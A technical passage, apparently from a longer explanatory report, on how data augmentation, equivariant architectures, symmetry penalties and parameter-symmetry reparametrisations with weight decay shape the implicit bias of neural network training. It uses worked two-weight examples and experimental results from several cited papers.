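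As λ increases, the best penalised solution moves continuously towards the hard-wired one, but it is normally still slightly asymmetric at any finite λ. In the two-weight model, by contrast, every positive λ selected the symmetric solution because a symmetric function could fit the data perfectly. Duan and Montúfar consider datasets with enough varied inputs that a perfect fit is usually impossible, so reducing the violation can worsen the fit.

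An experiment tested the theory on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 196 pixels, using a two-layer linear network with five hidden neurons. The symmetry was rotation by multiples of 90 degrees. The digit 9 was left out because it looks like a rotated 6.

Augmentation and hard-wiring reached similar accuracy on the rotated data, and the penalty nearly matched them with a suitable λ. All three took about 500 passes through their training data. Augmentation used four times as many examples as hard-wiring and about four times as many weights. The penalty needed the extra weights but not the extra examples. Under augmentation, the non-invariant part of the weights grew and then fell towards zero, so stopping training early may leave a model that still noticeably violates the symmetry.

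Duan and Montúfar also tried two-layer networks with nonlinear activations. Augmentation and hard-wiring again reached similar losses late in training, but more expressive networks had more difficulty learning invariance from data. The best solutions are proven to be equal only in the linear case.

### The bias that remains in equivariant networks

Hard-wiring a symmetry excludes asymmetric functions, but the implicit bias still determines which symmetric function training finds. *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks* (Chen and Zhu, 2023) analyses this for binary classification, using networks with equivariant layers, an invariant output and no nonlinear activations. The analysis assumes a finite group, infinitely small training steps, training data that some invariant classifier can separate, and a first layer general enough for the network to represent every invariant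 linear classifier.

If the transformations preserve lengths, training converges in direction to the invariant classifier with the largest margin. This is also the maximum-margin classifier for the dataset with each input replaced by the average over its orbit. For example, if the symmetry swaps the two coordinates and the only training example is (2, 1) with label +1, the average of (2, 1) and (1, 2) is (1.5, 1.5). The weights then converge to the direction (1, 1), whereas an ordinary linear classifier's weights converge to the direction (2, 1).

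A fully connected linear network trained on the augmented data converges to the same direction. Chen and Zhu show that this can fail when transformations change lengths. Their example is the transformation that sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₁, 2x₁ + x₂). Applying it twice returns the original input, so it forms a two-element group with the identity. The only training example is (1, 2), with label +1, and its transformed copy is (−1, 4).

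The hard-wired classifier has weights along (1, 1) and gives 3 on both inputs, as invariance requires. Augmented training converges to weights along (1, 2), which give 5 on the original and 7 on the copy. Both outputs are positive, so both examples are classified correctly, and the training data do not force the outputs to be equal. Training favours a large margin in Euclidean distance, which here leads to an asymmetric classifier. Chen and Zhu make augmentation and hard-wiring equivalent again by changing how the model measures lengths and angles.

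They also derive a smaller upper bound on test error for the equivariant network when the transformations preserve lengths. The ordinary bound depends on the length of the longest input, while the new one depends on the length of the longest orbit average. Averaging (3, −2) over the swap gives (0.5, 0.5), which reduces the length from 3.6 to 0.7. Averaging (2, 1) reduces it only from 2.24 to 2.12. The benefit therefore depends on how much the inputs vary within their orbits, and a larger group does not necessarily help more. As with ordinary linear classifiers, convergence to the maximum margin may be extremely slow.

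Equivariant hidden layers do not guarantee an invariant output. Lawrence, Georgiev and colleagues (2021) analyse linear networks with equivariant hidden layers and an unrestricted final layer in *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks*. A version of the Fourier transform for groups splits the network's overall function into basic patterns, much as the ordinary version splits a sound into frequencies. The researchers prove that training favours functions whose Fourier coefficients, which are matrices for many groups, have low rank, which roughly means that the function uses few patterns. Chen and Zhu point out that these classifiers need not be invariant, so the result does not explain why invariant networks do better on new data.

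### Bayesian networks and transformers

In some models, transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the weights. In w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, swapping the inputs is equivalent to swapping the weights. With full augmentation, swapping the weights therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so if gradient descent starts with equal weights, they remain equal. But networks usually start from random weights, which are not symmetric.

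*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) avoids this problem by training a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set, and averaging the model's predictions over that distribution. If w₁ and w₂ have independent normal distributions with the same mean and spread, swapping them leaves the joint distribution unchanged, even though almost every draw has unequal weights.

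They prove that, under full augmentation with a finite group, gradient descent preserves this symmetry at every step. The averaged prediction is then exactly equivariant, including on inputs far from the training data. The theorem requires several conditions:

- The prior and the starting distribution are symmetric.
- Transforming the weights of any distribution in the chosen family gives another distribution in that family.
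- The transformations preserve volume in the space of weights, and also preserve lengths when they act on the parameters that describe the distribution.

In practice, the model averages over a finite number of draws, so its predictions are only approximately equivariant. Dong and colleagues show that the bound on the error from sampling weights is proportional to one over the square root of the number of draws. An asymmetric prior can increase the augmented loss at the solution, but this effect disappears as the dataset grows.

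Ordinary transformers have no such guarantee, particularly when training includes only a few of the possible transformations. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a small transformer learns symmetries from a limited number of transformed copies. The transformer had two blocks with one attention head each, and no position markers. Its inputs were point clouds, which describe a three-dimensional shape by the coordinates of points on it.

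The transformer learned most efficiently from transformations that preserve angles. On ModelNet10, a dataset of shapes in ten categories, it learned translation and scaling from few transformed copies but needed more for rotation, and combinations of these transformations were harder still. In a synthetic dataset, the labels depended only on topological properties, such as how many holes a shape has, so distorting angles did not change the correct answer. The transformer needed many more copies to learn these angle-distorting transformations, and even then it was less accurate and violated the symmetry more.

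The researchers also trained on small transformations and tested on larger ones. The transformer became approximately invariant to translations, rotations and scaling beyond the training range. DeepSets, a simpler architecture for sets of points, performed close to random guessing on larger translations. Some of the invariance gained through augmentation therefore came from the architecture.

The internal calculations help explain this. In the transformer trained on translated shapes, attention often focused on one point of the shape, and the network combined its coordinates with those of the other points in a way consistent with subtraction, which gives differences that do not change when the whole shape moves. Santos-Escriche and colleagues could not get both high accuracy and translation invariance in a smaller model without the connections that carry each layer's input forward to its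 output. They conclude that augmentation should not be treated as a uniform substitute for an equivariant architecture. Their experiments cover only small models and point clouds, so the order of difficulty may differ for images or text.

### Averaging a finished model

Training without the symmetry and then replacing f with Qf makes the model symmetric, but it generally gives a different solution from training with the symmetry imposed. In the two-weight example, averaging (1.2, 0.6) over the swap gives (0.9, 0.9). The averaged model predicts 2.7 on the training point instead of 3, so it no longer fits the data.

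The original weights are the sum of a symmetric part, (0.9, 0.9), and an asymmetric part, (0.3, −0.3). On the input (2, 1), these contribute 2.7 and 0.3, which add up to the target of 3. Averaging removes the asymmetric part without adjusting the symmetric part, so the output falls to 2.7. If the developer imposes the symmetry during training, the symmetric part alone is fitted to the target, which gives weights of (1, 1).

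Averaging can still improve predictions on new data. Suppose new inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The original weights have a mean squared error of 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20, and the averaged weights 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Averaging worsens the training fit but removes 90% of the test error, while imposing the symmetry during training removes all of the test error.

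Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the average benefit for linear regression with normally distributed inputs and noisy labels. With 20 interchangeable inputs and one output, the only linear functions that ignore the order of the inputs are multiples of their sum, so averaging removes 19 of the 20 dimensions in which the weights can be wrong. For 50 training examples and noise of variance σ², their result gives an expected reduction in test error of 19σ²/29, or about 0.66σ².

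In this example, ordinary least squares has an expected error of 0.69σ² beyond the unavoidable noise. Averaging reduces it to about 0.034σ². Using only the sum of the inputs as the predictor from the start gives about 0.021σ², because all 50 examples then estimate a single weight.

The advantage of training with the symmetry can be much larger. *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (2021) analyses kernel methods, which predict from measures of similarity to the training examples. Averaging a standard kernel model after training does not improve it significantly. It removes only the asymmetric part of the error, so it helps little when most of the error is in the symmetric part. Data augmentation is equivalent to using an invariant kernel, which performs better.

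### Penalties on internal representations

A penalty can also act on an intermediate layer, which is useful when the final output should ignore a transformation but earlier layers should retain information about it. For example, an image classifier should label a rotated cat as a cat, but its earlier layers should retain the position of the cat's ears.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed such a penalty in *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*. They designed it for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector, and applied it to self-supervised learning, where the network trains without labels. The existing methods make two altered versions of each image and train the network to produce similar final outputs for both. Soft Equivariance Regularization (SER) adds an equivariance penalty to an earlier layer.

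For each image, SER works as follows:

1. Make two versions of the image with different combinations of rotation, reflection and scaling.
2. Pass both through the first few layers of the network, which gives two grids of patch vectors.
3. Apply the transformation that relates the two versions to the first grid. If one version is rotated by 90 degrees and the other by 270 degrees, this means rotating the first grid by 180 degrees.
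4. Penalise the network if corresponding patches in the two grids do not match.

The rotations are multiples of 90 degrees, so rotating a grid only moves its vectors to new positions. If the penalty were only a squared difference, the network could make it zero by giving every patch the same vector. To prevent this, SER uses a contrastive loss, which requires corresponding patches to be more similar to each other than to patches from other images.

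Random cropping is standard in this kind of training, but crops do not form a group because the pixels they remove cannot be restored. Lee and colleagues therefore split each batch of images into one part that receives the usual augmentations, including cropping, and another that is not cropped. They compute the equivariance penalty only on the uncropped part.

They tested SER mainly with an existing training method called MoCo-v3 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. After training, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs. With SER, the classifier's accuracy increased from 68.44% to 69.28%. A control with the same batch changes but a penalty strength of zero reached 68.82%, so the penalty itself accounts for 0.46 percentage points of the 0.84-point gain.

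The effect depended on which layer the penalty acted on:

| Position of the penalty | ImageNet accuracy | Rotation equivariance of the final representation |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 68.44% | 0.804 |
| Layer 3 | 69.28% | 0.840 |
| Layer 9 | 68.72% | 0.888 |
| Layer 12, the last | 68.18% | 0.924 |

Higher equivariance scores mean that the representation changes more predictably when the image rotates. Moving the penalty towards the output raised this score but lowered accuracy, which at the last layer fell below that of the network without a penalty. Accuracy probably fell because the main objective trains the final representation to ignore the alterations, while the equivariance penalty trains it to retain information about some of them. Lee and colleagues also moved the equivariance losses of two older methods from the last layer to the third, which raised accuracy from 68.95% to 69.51%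 for one and from 67.55% to 68.23% for the other.

SER also helped on tasks where geometry matters more. With MoCo-v3, accuracy rose by 1.22 percentage points on images with disturbances such as small shifts and rotations. Mean average precision, the standard measure for locating objects in photographs, rose by 1.7 points. SER increased training computation by only 0.8%. But it imposes equivariance only approximately and only on an intermediate layer, so it does not guarantee that the final output has any particular symmetry.

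### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wiring | An architecture designed for the group | Exact symmetry on all inputs | Design work, and the data cannot overrule a wrong symmetry |
| Full augmentation | Labels, a rule for transforming them, and a group small enough to list | The hard-wired solution as global optimum in deep linear networks, under the conditions of Duan and Montúfar; no general guarantee for nonlinear networks | As many copies of the dataset as the group has members |
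| Augmentation with a sample of transformations | Labels and a way to draw transformations | No exact symmetry in general; the result depends on the architecture and the group | One more training example for each transformed copy |
| Penalty on the output | A choice of λ, but no labels for the penalty term | The hard-wired solution in the limit of large λ, for deep linear networks | Usually extra evaluations on transformed inputs, and possibly more saddles |
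| Penalty on an internal layer | A known way for the group to act on that layer | Nothing about the symmetry of the final output | 0.8% more training computation in SER |
| Averaging after training | A finished model and a group small enough to average over | Exact symmetry, but possibly a worse fit to the training data | Usually one evaluation per group member for every prediction |

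## Changing the bias through the symmetries of the parameters

A developer can also change the implicit bias by changing how the function depends on its weights, which adds or removes parameter symmetries. Unlike task symmetries, parameter symmetries usually contain no information about the right answers. Much of their effect on training comes from weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector that pulls the weights towards zero.

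### A weight written as a product

Suppose a model has one weight w, and its loss on the data is (w − y)², which is lowest at w = y. Weight decay adds γw², where γ is its strength, and moves the minimum to y/(1 + γ), which is smaller than y but never zero.

Now write w as a product uv, train u and v, and apply the decay to both:

(uv − y)² + γ(u² + v²)

Doubling u and halving v still leaves uv unchanged, but it can change the decay term. Among all pairs with product w, the smallest value of u² + v² is 2|w|, which occurs when u and v have the same size. Minimising over u and v is therefore the same as minimising

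(w − y)² + 2γ|w|.

If y is positive, the slope for positive w is 2(w − y) + 2γ, which is zero at w = y − γ. Once γ reaches y, the slope is positive for every positive w and the minimum is at zero. In general, the result is y moved towards zero by γ, and exactly zero once γ reaches |y|. For y = 0.3:

| Decay strength γ | Result with decay on w | Result with decay on u and v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
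| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0 |

Statisticians use a penalty proportional to |w|, called an L1 penalty, to get sparse models, in which many weights are exactly zero. Gradient descent works poorly with this penalty because |w| has a kink at zero, whereas the product version is smooth.

Ziyin and Wang (*spred*, 2022) prove that the product and L1 versions of the problem have the same solutions for a general loss, including that of a neural network. Each local minimum of the product version also corresponds to a local minimum of the L1 version, so the product adds no extra local minima. They checked this on linear regression problems with known solutions. The product version matched the known solution at every level of sparsity they tried, while gradient descent on the L1 penalty never reached a sparse solution.

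Without decay, gradient descent on the square roots of the weights also favoured a sparse fit in the two-weight model, but only when it started very close to zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization* (2026) points out that this bias vanishes when the starting weights are large. Training then behaves as if it had a penalty on squared weights, which does not set weights to zero. Explicit decay on the factors gives sparsity in that case too.

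### How a mirror symmetry leads to a constraint

Swapping u and v reflects the (u, v) plane across the line u = v, and swapping them while reversing both signs reflects it across the line u = −v. Both reflections leave uv unchanged. The two lines cross at (0, 0), and strong weight decay drives the weights to that point.

Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, shows that the common parameter symmetries of neural networks all include reflections like these. Let θ be the list of all weights and n a direction of length one in the space of weights. The loss ℓ has a mirror symmetry if

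ℓ(θ) = ℓ(θ − 2(n·θ)n)

for every θ. The mirror is the set of weights with n·θ = 0, and this equation is the constraint. A more general version reflects several directions at once. For the total loss ℓ(θ) + γ‖θ‖², Ziyin proves that:

1. On the mirror, the gradient has no component across it, whatever the strength of the decay.
2. For any weights off the mirror, there is a decay strength above which moving them straight onto it lowers the total loss.
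3. Above some decay strength, every minimum lies on the mirror.

The first result holds because mirror-image points have the same loss, so at any point on the mirror the slope perpendicular to it is zero. Gradient descent that starts on the mirror therefore never leaves it. For example, if u starts at 0.5 and v at −0.5, and the target for their product is 0.3, training without decay stays on the line u = −v. The product can't be positive on that line, so training ends with both parameters at zero.

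The second result follows from the Pythagorean theorem. If the weights are at distance s from the mirror, their squared length is s² greater than that of their projection onto it. Moving the weights to their projection therefore reduces the weight decay penalty by γs². The move also changes the fitting loss, but by an amount that does not depend on γ, so a large enough γ always makes the total loss lower at the projection.

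The third result assumes a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, which any smooth loss has on a bounded region. Enough decay then makes the total loss convex, with a single minimum. The reflection of this minimum is also a minimum, so the two must be the same point, which is on the mirror. Weaker decay can also put the only minimum on the mirror. In the product model with y = 0.3 and γ = 0.4, the total loss is not convex, but its only minimum is at (0, 0).

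Different symmetries lead to different constraints:

| Parameter symmetry | Transformation that leaves the loss unchanged | What strong decay favours |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Multiply u by a non-zero number and divide v by it | Both at zero, hence sparse weights |
| Rotation | Rotate the output of one weight matrix and undo the rotation in the next | Matrices of lower rank |
| Permutation | Exchange two units together with their connections | Two identical units |

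A permutation symmetry need not send any weight to zero. In Ziyin's example, the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + γ(w₁² + w₂²) is lowest at w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + γ), so the weights are equal and nonzero for every positive γ.

Noise in the training steps can have the same effect as decay. Suppose there is no decay, u and v are very small, and the target for uv switches at random between 1.3 and −0.7, with an average of 0.3. Each gradient step multiplies u + v by roughly 1 + 2ηy, where η is the step size and y is the current target. With η = 0.1, the two factors are 1.26 and 0.86. Their product is 1.08, so u + v grows and the weights move away from zero. With η = 0.5, the factors are 2.3 and 0.3. Their product is 0.69, so u + v shrinks. The difference u − v shrinks at both step sizes, so with the larger steps the weights collapse to zero, even though the best value of uv is 0.3.

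Ziyin gives the general condition for the weights to converge to a single mirror. Each step multiplies their distance from the mirror by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature across the mirror for the current batch. The distance converges to zero exactly when the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative. The analysis assumes that the weights are already near the mirror and that the rest of the model changes much more slowly.

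The experimental results match these predictions. In linear regression with 200 inputs and no decay, ordinary weights did not become sparse at any step size, while product weights became sparser as the step size rose. A product of two 200-by-200 matrices lost rank as the gradients became noisier, but kept its full rank when Ziyin added connections that broke the rotation symmetry.

Ziyin also trained ResNet18, an image classifier with about 10 million weights, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Groups of units in its second-to-last layer responded almost identically when it was trained with weight decay, but rarely without it. In transformers with one or two attention layers, the query and key matrices, which determine how much each position draws on every other, lost rank together as weight decay increased.

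Language models have many symmetries of this kind, and Zhao and colleagues list several for transformers. Multiplying the query weights by an invertible matrix and compensating in the key weights leaves the output unchanged, as does exchanging two attention heads with all their weights. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models, adds a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, and multiplying one thin matrix by an invertible matrix and compensating in the other leaves that product unchanged. Rotations are a special case of this symmetry, so strong weight decay on the two thin matrices should favour updates of even lower rank.

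### Adding a symmetry to enforce a constraint

Ziyin turns the theorem into an algorithm called DCS, for "differentiable constraint by symmetry". The developer chooses the directions in weight space along which the coordinates should be zero, writes each coordinate as a product of two new numbers, and applies decay to those numbers. As in the scalar example, this amounts to an L1 penalty on the chosen coordinates. The new parametrisation can still represent every setting of the original weights, so strong evidence in the data can override the constraint.

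Applying this to every weight separately gives Ziyin and Wang's method. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet18 and one with product weights both reached about 93% test accuracy. The network with product weights was very sparse, and zeroing all its weights smaller than one millionth had no discernible effect on accuracy. Ziyin and Wang report that training steps take less than 5% longer for this type of network. The product doubles the number of weights in training, but Ziyin measured less than 10% extra memory when processing 128 images at a time.

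In a linear model, the constraint can even be a task symmetry, as in the shared account example. DCS works on individual coordinates, so we first give the difference between the weights its own coordinate, d, by writing w₁ = m + d and w₂ = m − d. The swap symmetry requires d = 0. We then write d = pq and add α(p² + q²) to the loss.

Suppose the account has two records, a correct balance of 3 for (2, 1) and a mistaken one of 2.7 for (1, 2). The weights (1.1, 0.8) fit both perfectly but treat the two people differently. Adding the swap penalty λ(w₁ − w₂)² to the sum of squared errors reduces the difference between the weights to 0.3/(1 + 2λ), which is not zero for any finite λ. With the product, the difference is 0.3 − α until α reaches 0.3, and zero from then on. The model then predicts 2.85 for both records. At least in this example, the product removes the asymmetry completely at a finite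 strength, unlike the squared penalty in Duan and Montúfar's networks, which always left them slightly asymmetric.

However, weights at (0, 0) receive no gradient, so they cannot recover if they are needed later. Ziyin trained a linear model on ten tasks in a row, each with 100 examples. The number of dead weights rose steadily from task to task with product weights but stayed very low with ordinary weights. Adding a little noise to the gradients solved the problem, and so did adding a small fixed random number to each trained weight.

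### Removing symmetries to avoid collapse

The constraint itself is sometimes the unwanted solution, as when networks collapse into states where many units are dead or identical, or where their internal representations have very low rank. Portilheiro and colleagues find an extreme case, which they call "heat death", when they analyse noisy training in the limit where explicit regularisation goes to zero. With activations such as ReLU, the symmetries favour inactive neurons, and the long-run distribution can concentrate on networks whose output vanishes.

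Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, develop the random-number fix into a general method called syre. The developer draws a small random number for each weight before training and keeps these numbers fixed. If θ₀ is the list of these offsets, the loss becomes

ℓ(θ + θ₀) + γ‖θ‖².

Adding random offsets to the weights is equivalent to keeping the original model and decaying its weights towards a random point near zero instead of zero. Without decay, the offsets would only relabel the weights and shift every symmetry, but combined with decay they move the minimum of the penalty off the mirrors.

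In the product model, suppose u decays towards 0.01 and v towards −0.02. The gradient at (0, 0) is now −2γ times (0.01, −0.02), so training moves away from that point instead of getting stuck there. The decay still shrinks the product, which ends very close to zero when y = 0.3 and γ = 0.4.

Ziyin and colleagues prove that random offsets remove all reflection symmetries with probability one if the loss has only countably many of them and satisfies a technical condition. The developer does not need to know what the symmetries are. Rotations produce uncountably many reflections, so for these they propose also giving each weight a slightly different decay strength. Their experiments used only the random offsets. How strongly the method breaks a symmetry depends on the decay strength multiplied by the size of the offsets. By default, they recommend offsets about a hundredth the size of typical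 starting weights.

In the main test on unlabelled images, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, with a self-supervised method called SimCLR. Developers who use SimCLR normally discard the last layer after training, because the layer before it gives better representations. Ziyin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each:

| Training | Share of near-zero directions in the learned features | Accuracy from the second-to-last layer | Accuracy from the last layer |
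|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 46.8% | 22.2% |
| Larger offsets, final layers only | 0% | 46.8% | 31.7% |
| Smaller offsets, final layers only | 0% | 46.2% | 32.5% |
| Smaller offsets, all layers | 0% | 45.4% | 32.4% |

The offsets raised the accuracy of the last layer by about ten percentage points. This closed roughly two-fifths of the gap between the layers (about half, according to the paper), so symmetry explains only part of the gap. The last layer was still clearly worse even after its features regained full rank. Applying the offsets to all layers slightly reduced the accuracy of the layer that developers use.

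The method also helped with long sequences of tasks. A small image classifier trained on ten versions of MNIST, each with its pixels in a different order, collapsed after the sixth task, but with syre its accuracy stayed about the same throughout. In a simulated walking task where the friction of the ground kept changing, syre preserved the controller's rank and gave better performance than decay alone. Fully connected networks on MNIST and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 lost rank and accuracy under strong decay, and syre prevented much of this loss.

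Syre made little difference where collapse was not a problem. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 was about as accurate with small offsets as without them. Ziyin and colleagues describe the added time as negligible, but their measurements vary. The time per batch rose from 18.4 to 19.2 milliseconds for the ResNet with batches of 512 images, and from 39 to 47 milliseconds for a vision transformer with batches of 128. They also warn that a model without any symmetry may overfit more easily.

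### Designing a parametrisation for a chosen bias

Aladrah and colleagues use noise rather than decay to create the bias, and they choose the parametrisation so that the bias favours particular values. Their starting point is again w = uv. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to w, one gradient step changes u to u − ηgv and v to v − ηgu. Squaring and subtracting gives

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (u² − v²).

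The terms proportional to η cancel, so u² − v² never changes when the steps are infinitely small. The paper calls half this quantity the charge, by analogy with conserved quantities in physics. Steps of ordinary size each shrink the charge a little. For example, if u = 1, v = 0.2 and ηg = 0.1, one step gives u = 0.98 and v = 0.1. The product w falls by about half, from 0.2 to 0.098, while u² − v² falls by only 1%, from 0.96 to 0.9504.

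If the model fits every example exactly, g becomes zero and the charge stops shrinking. Differences between batches, or noise that the developer adds to the targets, keep g fluctuating, so the charge continues to fall. Aladrah and colleagues prove that the charge converges to zero, so that training ends with u² = v², if w is held fixed and η² times the average of g⁴ is less than twice the average of g².

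We can see which values of w this favours by measuring how much of the (u, v) plane corresponds to each value when the charge is near zero. Around a point (u, v), small fixed ranges of w and charge cover an area proportional to 1/(u² + v²). At zero charge, u² + v² equals 2|w|, and every non-zero w has two such points, (u, v) and (−u, −v). The total weight is therefore proportional to 2/(2|w|) = 1/|w|. A value of 0.1 has ten times the weight of a value of 1, so the geometry favours values of w near zero.

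This argument assumes that w changes much faster than the charge, as it did in the example. The weight 1/|w| describes the geometry of the parametrisation, and Aladrah and colleagues do not claim that training reaches each value of w with a frequency given by this weight.

The conservation law also depends on the optimiser. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reviews work on how an optimiser's design can preserve or break a symmetry of the loss. SignGD, for example, moves both weights by the same amount, so a step of 0.1 takes (u, v) from (1, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.1). The charge u² − v² no longer changes slowly, and falls from 0.96 to 0.80 in this one step.

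To favour values other than zero, Aladrah and colleagues combine u and v into a complex number ζ = u + iv and choose a polynomial P(ζ). The imaginary part of P gives the weight w, up to a constant factor, and the real part gives the charge. The charge is conserved under infinitely small steps for any P. Each point contributes a geometric weight proportional to 1/|P′(ζ)|², where P′ is the derivative of P, and this weight grows without limit near the zeros of P′. The developer therefore chooses P so that P′ is zero where w has the wanted values and the charge is zero.

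The choice P = ζ²/2 gives back w = uv, which favours zero. For weights of −1 or +1, the paper uses P = ζ³ + 3ζ and takes half its imaginary part:

w = ½v(3u² − v² + 3).

When u = 0, this is ½(3v − v³), which equals 1 at v = 1 and −1 at v = −1. The curve is flat at both points, so a gradient step there changes nothing, whatever the data. Noise therefore cannot move a weight away from either value, but the data also cannot correct a weight that has settled at the wrong one.

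The experiment used a simulated Ising model, a system of magnetic spins that each point up or down. It had 60 spins and so 1,770 pairs, and each pair had an interaction of −1 or +1. The task was to recover all the interactions from the energies of 1,062 random spin arrangements. With fewer observations than unknowns, infinitely many sets of real-valued interactions fit the data perfectly. Three linear models, one of them with an explicit penalty on (w² − 1)², gave the following results over ten runs:

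| Model | Total absolute error over the 1,770 interactions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 893 |
| Explicit penalty | 2.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Designed parametrisation | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Ordinary regression was wrong by about 0.5 per interaction. The other two models recovered every interaction almost exactly, with a negligible difference between their errors. The designed parametrisation therefore had the same effect as a penalty, although it also needed artificial noise on the training targets, which the other models did not have.

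The test was favourable in other ways. Aladrah and colleagues chose each method's settings by comparing its output with the true interactions, which a developer would not normally know. All ten runs used the same interactions, observations and starting weights, and differed only in training noise.

### From weights to behaviour

These methods can make weights sparse, discrete or equal, and they can lower or preserve the rank of a matrix. To correct an unwanted bias, the developer also has to know which of these properties the desired solution has. In the Ising experiment, the true weights were known to be −1 or +1, and in a linear model the weights directly determine every prediction.

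Without such knowledge, the correction can make the solution worse. In the shared-account model, product weights with weak decay favour the sparse solution (1.5, 0), which is further from the correct weights (1, 1) than the result of ordinary gradient descent.

Sparsity can also keep a misleading feature and discard a reliable one. Suppose that two uncorrelated inputs predict the training labels. One is reliable, with a best weight of 0.3. The other is predictive only in the training set, with a best weight of 0.8. If both weights are products with a decay of 0.4, the reliable one falls to zero and the misleading one to 0.4. Whether a weight survives depends on how strongly the training data support it, not on whether the relationship will hold elsewhere.

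DCS could impose the swap symmetry on the shared-account model because the swap acts on the weights in a simple way. In a deep network, there is usually no known set of weight directions that must be zero for the model to give the same answer when its inputs are swapped. Ziyin lists using parameter symmetries to learn data symmetries as a problem for future work.

Full augmentation is one possible link, because it makes exchanging w₁ and w₂ a mirror symmetry of the loss and so favours equal weights. But the information about the task comes from the transformed examples, and the parameter symmetry only affects how training uses that information.

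The experiments are also small by current standards. The largest networks in Ziyin's work and in the work on removing symmetries are image classifiers about the size of ResNet18, and the transformers in Ziyin's experiments have at most two layers. Ziyin and colleagues leave large language models to future research. They measured accuracy, rank and rewards, but did not test whether removing symmetries makes a network learn one rule rather than another when both fit its training data.

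## Choosing the strength of the regulariser and counting its costs

In the two-weight model, every positive penalty strength λ led to the same weights, because a symmetric function could fit the single training point perfectly. With real data the choice of λ matters, because observations contain noise and many symmetries hold only approximately. A strong penalty suppresses both the differences that come from noise and the real ones.

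### The trade-off in the two-weight model

Suppose the two people who share an account pay in different currencies, so the true weights w₁ and w₂ differ by d = w₁ − w₂. We record the balance once for the input (2, 1) and once for (1, 2). The records, y₁ and y₂, each contain independent noise with variance s².

The true balances are 2w₁ + w₂ and w₁ + 2w₂, and their difference is the asymmetry d. Without a penalty, least squares estimates d as y₁ − y₂. This estimate is right on average, but its variance is 2s² because both records contribute noise.

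Let S and D be the sum and difference of the fitted weights. The sum of squared errors plus the swap penalty is then

½(3S − y₁ − y₂)² + ½(D − (y₁ − y₂))² + λD².

The penalty does not involve S, so it leaves the fitted sum unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

D = (y₁ − y₂)/(1 + 2λ).

The penalty therefore multiplies the estimated asymmetry by k = 1/(1 + 2λ). The mean squared error of the estimate is

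(1 − k)²d² + 2k²s².

The first term is the error from shrinking the real asymmetry, and the second is the error from noise. The total is lowest at k = d²/(d² + 2s²), which means λ = s²/d². For s = 0.5:

| True asymmetry d | Best λ | Error with no penalty | Error with exact symmetry | Error with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.037 |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
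| 3 | 0.028 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.47 |

Exact symmetry gives a lower error than no penalty when d² is less than 2s². If the asymmetry is much smaller than the noise, exact symmetry is almost as good as the best penalty and needs no tuning. If the asymmetry is much larger, even the best penalty removes only about 5% of the error, and for d = 3 any λ above about 0.06 is worse than no penalty. A soft penalty helps most between these extremes. At d² = 2s², it has half the error of either exact symmetry or no penalty.

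More data reduce the noise but not the asymmetry. With n records of each input, the variance falls to 2s²/n. For d = 0.2, exact symmetry does better than no penalty up to 12 records of each input, and worse from 13 onwards. If the symmetry holds exactly, d is zero and imposing it does no harm at any sample size. The choice between soft and exact symmetry therefore depends on how large the violation is likely to be relative to the noise at the available sample size.

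The best λ stays at s²/d² if the loss is a sum over examples. Most training code uses an average instead, and the best λ is then inversely proportional to the number of examples.

### Approximate symmetries

Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, analyse the same trade-off for much more general models. They call a symmetry approximate if all its transformations preserve the correct output up to a small error, and partial if only some of them do. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 when tilted by 20 degrees but not when turned upside down, so its rotation symmetry is partial.

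The bound is the sum of two errors. One is the generalisation error, which is the gap between a model's error on the training set and its error on new data. Symmetry lowers the bound on this gap by removing dimensions in which the data can vary. For six-dimensional data and n training examples, the bound on the gap shrinks like n^(−1/6) without symmetry and like n^(−1/3) with the three-dimensional group of rotations. With a million examples, these factors are 0.1 and 0.01, before multiplying by constants.

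The approximation error is the lowest error that any function in the model class can reach. The bound on it grows with the share of the group's transformations that the model has to respect. The sum of the two bounds has a single minimum, so an intermediate amount of symmetry can be best. But a developer can't use this formula to find the right amount. Petrache and Trivedi do not expect such a general bound to be sharp, and the amount of symmetry that minimises an upper bound may not minimise the actual error.

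A task can also have several symmetries that hold to different degrees. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries*, give each symmetry its own penalty and strength. For each layer, the penalty is the squared distance from the weights to the nearest weights with that symmetry. In the two-weight model this squared distance is (w₁ − w₂)²/2, which is the swap penalty up to a constant factor.

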